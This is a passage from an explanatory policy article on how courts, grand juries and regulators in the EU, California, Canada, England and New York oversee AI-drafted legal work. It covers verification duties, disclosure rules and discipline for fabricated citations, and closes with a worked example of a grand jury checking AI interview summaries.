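The EU's AI Act tries to make oversight possible through system design. It classes AI as high-risk if its purpose is to help a court research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. It treats similar tools for arbitration and other alternatives to court the same way. The category excludes AI for purely administrative tasks, such as removing names from judgments. The Act's preamble says that AI may support judges but that humans must make the final decision.

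Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the developer of a high-risk system must build it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The organisation must also keep the system logs it controls for at least six months. National regulators enforce these duties but may not interfere with the independence of courts.

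European courts do not have to comply with the duties for high-risk AI systems yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will apply to court tools from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

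Article 26 could help people like the benefits clerk with 60 letters a day, if regulators take "authority" to include the time to use it. Otherwise, an employer could give her an override button but only seven minutes a letter. The Act also has gaps. A developer can argue that its tool is not high-risk because it performs only a preparatory task. A tool that summarises testimony might seem to qualify for this exemption, although a judge who relies on an incomplete summary could decide the case wrongly. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include writing policy advice, so these duties would not normally apply to a consultant's report like Deloitte's.

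### Checking, records and a second reader

California's rule 10.430 also requires each court's policy to make people who create or use AI material take reasonable steps to verify it and correct any errors. A court can enforce this against its staff as their employer. For judges deciding cases, standard 10.80, which took effect the same day, contains nearly the same provisions with "should" in place of "must". The standard is only advice and carries no penalty.

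The standard also covers material that other people prepare for the judge. A California judge who signed a clerk's AI draft without checking it would therefore have failed to follow the standard, whether or not the judge knew about the AI. Under the state's model policy, as summarised by the Judicial Council of California (2025), the person who "uses or authorizes" AI material is responsible for it. That wording could make both the clerk and the judge responsible.

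The rule is weaker on omissions. The task force removed the words "complete" and "incomplete" from its draft, partly so that compliance could be checked. This is understandable, since omissions are hard to prove, but it means a staff attorney could verify every sentence of an AI summary, comply with the rule, and still miss evidence that the summary left out.

Records would help investigators more than they would help the drafter. An English judge, for example, learned from a solicitor's chat history where a false quotation came from. A useful record would include the prompts, the uploaded files, the AI's output, and the name of the person who checked each important claim against its source. Judges have good reason to keep their deliberations secret, so a court could seal these records and open them only if a higher court or an investigator asked.

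A second reader who reads only the finished draft is less useful. The senior prosecutor in the English case, for example, did not expose the false citation. An office could instead ask the second reader to start from the evidence and look for a reason the draft is wrong, as the opponent would. This would take longer, so it probably makes sense only for the claims that decide the outcome.

### What disclosure can and cannot do

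California's AI disclosure rule for courts is narrow. The draft of rule 10.430 would have required a notice when AI wrote a "substantial portion" of a work for the public. Many commenters wanted a definition, and one asked whether "substantial" meant a percentage of the text or an important part of it. The task force replaced the phrase, and courts must now disclose AI use only when the final work "consists entirely" of AI output. The notice must name the system and describe how the court used it. Read literally, the rule would not require a notice for a ten-page AI document that contained one sentence written by a person. Standard 10.80, which covers judges deciding cases, recommends only that they consider disclosure.

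The EU's AI Act has a similar exception. Article 50, which is separate from the duties for high-risk systems, requires a label on AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest. The label is not required if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. In both cases, human involvement can replace disclosure, even though readers cannot tell how careful that person was.

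The task force had reason to be cautious, because a notice that AI helped with a ruling does not tell readers whether the judge checked one citation or all of them. Readers may also think no person was involved, even if the notice explains otherwise. This could harm only people who admit to using AI, which would give staff a reason to avoid useful tools or to hide their use, as some Chinese journalists have.

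Unless the use of AI is disclosed, nobody knows what to examine. Future of Good's *Little disclosure of AI in Canadian policing and criminal justice systems* reports that the Ontario commission's earlier research found that Canadian police and justice bodies did not have to reveal the AI tools they used, and that it was unclear how people could challenge decisions made with AI. A defendant who does not know that AI summarised a recorded interview may accept the summary rather than ask for the recording.

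Recent Canadian guidelines and proposals try to identify which disclosures about AI are useful. Mach (2026), in *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*, reports that federally appointed judges will not usually need to disclose their own use of AI, just as they do not disclose help from a law clerk. The court itself must instead disclose which tools it uses, how it approved them and what safeguards apply. Ontario's proposed public registry of AI systems would do something similar for criminal justice. Both measures would help the public identify tools that may need scrutiny, but they would not help a losing party work out which paragraph of a decision to check.

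In England and Wales, a working group of the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, rejected a general duty on lawyers to declare AI use (Carolino, 2026, *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*). But it recommended that witnesses of fact declare that AI did not generate or influence the substance of their statements, and that experts declare their use of AI. This distinction makes sense because a judge can test a lawyer's argument whoever wrote it, while a witness's account is valuable only if it is the witness's own. A witness declaration might prevent something like the AI-written victim statement at Jerome Gibson's sentencing, although the proposal covers civil cases and Gibson's was criminal.

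A notice would be much more useful if it described what the AI did and how someone checked its work. "AI assisted with this ruling" gives a losing party almost no idea what to check. If the notice instead read "AI summarised the testimony of five witnesses, and a staff attorney compared three of the summaries with the recordings", the party would know to check the other two summaries first. If every ruling carried the same short form, including rulings written without AI, judges who honestly disclosed using it would also stand out less.

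### After an error

In mid-November 2026, New York State Senator Michelle Hinchey introduced a bill to discipline judges who, in the Queens Daily Eagle's description, "recklessly use" AI. Issuing an order containing "fabricated legal authority", meaning a statute or case that does not exist, would be misconduct. The State Commission on Judicial Conduct, already the only body in the state that can publicly admonish a judge or remove one from the bench, would investigate how culpable the judge was and whether the fabrication affected the outcome, then decide whether to sanction the judge. Hinchey plans to push for the bill to pass in the 2027 session.

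Culpability matters because even a careful judge will sometimes miss an error. A judge who knew that a case was invented should face the most severe sanction, and one who opened none of the cases in an AI draft was at least reckless. A judge who opened all of them and misread one acted neither knowingly nor recklessly. The commission, not the legislature, would rule on each judge's conduct, and whether a precedent exists does not depend on anyone's politics. These are reasons not to see such a law as a threat to judicial independence, as some judges might.

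The bill might still miss some of the worst conduct. Henry Wingate is a federal judge, so the commission could not discipline him. If a New York judge had issued the same orders, the nonexistent *Cousins* decision would seem to count as fabricated legal authority, but the 11 invented plaintiffs would not, because they are false facts about the case. The newspaper's account also mentions no penalty for refusing to explain an error. The commission could address some of this when weighing culpability by treating a judge who promptly admits a mistake more leniently than one who hides it.

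Lawyers already face sanctions for false citations, so proposals for them mostly clarify existing duties. New York's courts have proposed a model rule on using AI in court papers, and the English working group wants a practice direction that explains the current sanctions.

Ontario's commission also proposes helping defence lawyers, the people most likely to find errors. According to So, it wants more money for Legal Aid Ontario so that they can respond to AI evidence, and a centre to train them and support test cases. This would pay for an opponent to look for mistakes, whereas many of the other safeguards rely on authors to find their own. It would only cover work on behalf of people accused of crimes.

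None of these measures gives the reader of a policy report a right to a correction. An agency could print on the cover the name of an officer who must answer specific challenges within, say, 30 days and publish a dated list of changes. This would take little work for a report with few readers, and a student who found an invented source would have someone to write to.

### A grand jury report from start to finish

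Suppose the civil grand jury investigating a county department's closed complaints has interviewed twelve people and wants AI to summarise the interviews and draft its findings. CGJA advises against both uses, and specifically against putting interview notes or draft findings into a prompt. The secrecy rules behind this guidance are law, though the guidance itself is not, and a juror who reveals what the jury discussed commits a misdemeanor.

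The jury therefore cannot use a public chatbot. It would need at least its legal adviser's approval and a closed system that kept its evidence from the vendor and the county. If the adviser said no, the jury should summarise the interviews itself. Rule 10.430 might also apply, because its definition of court staff includes volunteers and others "working for or on behalf of the court", though it does not mention grand jurors.

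The table covers the case where the adviser approves a closed system. For each step, it separates what the law requires from what CGJA advises and what the jury could add.

| Step | Law requires | CGJA advises | The jury could also |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using AI | Secrecy | No confidential prompts and no AI-written report | Keep a record of every prompt |
| Checking summaries | A report based on the jury's own investigation | Enough sources to confirm each statement | Have jurors who attended correct each summary |
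| Testing findings | A meeting with the subject of the investigation, unless the court decides it would be detrimental | An exit interview and legal review | Ask a named juror to try to disprove each finding |
| Voting | A supermajority, usually 12 of 19 | A full discussion with all jurors present | Vote on each finding separately |
| Releasing the report | Submission to the court, and a copy to the department two working days before release | Withdrawal and a new vote if the department finds an error | Describe the AI's role in the methodology |
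| After release | A county response, and keeping the report and responses for five years | Follow-up by a later jury | Seal the AI records with the evidence |

The system's one-page summary of an interview with an inspector leaves out her remark that inspectors record their visits in a separate database. According to CGJA, at least two jurors must attend every interview, and those two are the best people to check the summary because they heard what she said. They compare it with their notes and restore the remark. If everyone had consented to a recording, they could check the summary against that as well.

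The AI has also drafted a finding that the department closed 312 complaints without inspecting anything, because the "inspected" column in the complaint log was blank. The juror assigned to disprove the finding asks for the separate database. The law gives grand juries free access to public records in the county, with exceptions such as medical records. The database shows visits for 290 of the complaints, so the jury rewrites the finding to state that the department closed 22 complaints with no record of an inspection. The new wording also allows for the possibility that an inspector visited and forgot to record it.

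At the exit interview, the jurors may discuss this finding with the head of the department but may not share their recommendations. They can ask her how she would solve the problem and what it would cost, as CGJA suggests in its *Journal*. The jurors then vote on the report, not on the AI's summaries. Twelve votes would satisfy the law even if some of those jurors had never looked at the database. A separate vote on this finding, with the 22 complaint files on the table, would give them a reason to look at the evidence.

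The jury would probably not have to disclose its use of AI. Even if rule 10.430 applied, jurors had rewritten part of the text, so AI did not produce all of it. But grand jury reports often have an obvious place for a disclosure. The Contra Costa County Grand Jury (2026), in a report on the inspector general of the regional rail system BART, listed the interviews, meeting recordings and public documents it had used under "Methodology". The complaints jury could add to a similar list:

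> A closed AI system summarised twelve interviews and drafted the findings. Two jurors who attended each interview corrected its summary. A juror checked every finding against the department's records.

This identifies no witness, as the law requires, and tells the department that jurors looked at original records.

The department could still contest the finding. Suppose it notices, during the two working days before release, that five of the 22 complaints were duplicates. It can tell the jury, which can withdraw the report, check the files and change the number to 17. The new version would need another supermajority vote and the court's approval. If the department notices only after release, the county can dispute the number in its formal response but cannot make the jury correct it. A later jury could publish the right number after its own investigation.

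That jury might want to know how the mistake happened, but the records could be gone. Section 924.4 of the Penal Code, as CGJA describes it, lets a jury pass on evidence it acquired from non-jurors, which may not include an AI summary the jury made for itself. CGJA recommends sealing evidence that a jury does not pass on for at least a year and destroying other confidential documents at the end of the term. Jurors could therefore delete the prompts and uncorrected summaries weeks before the county's response arrives, unless they choose to seal them with the evidence.
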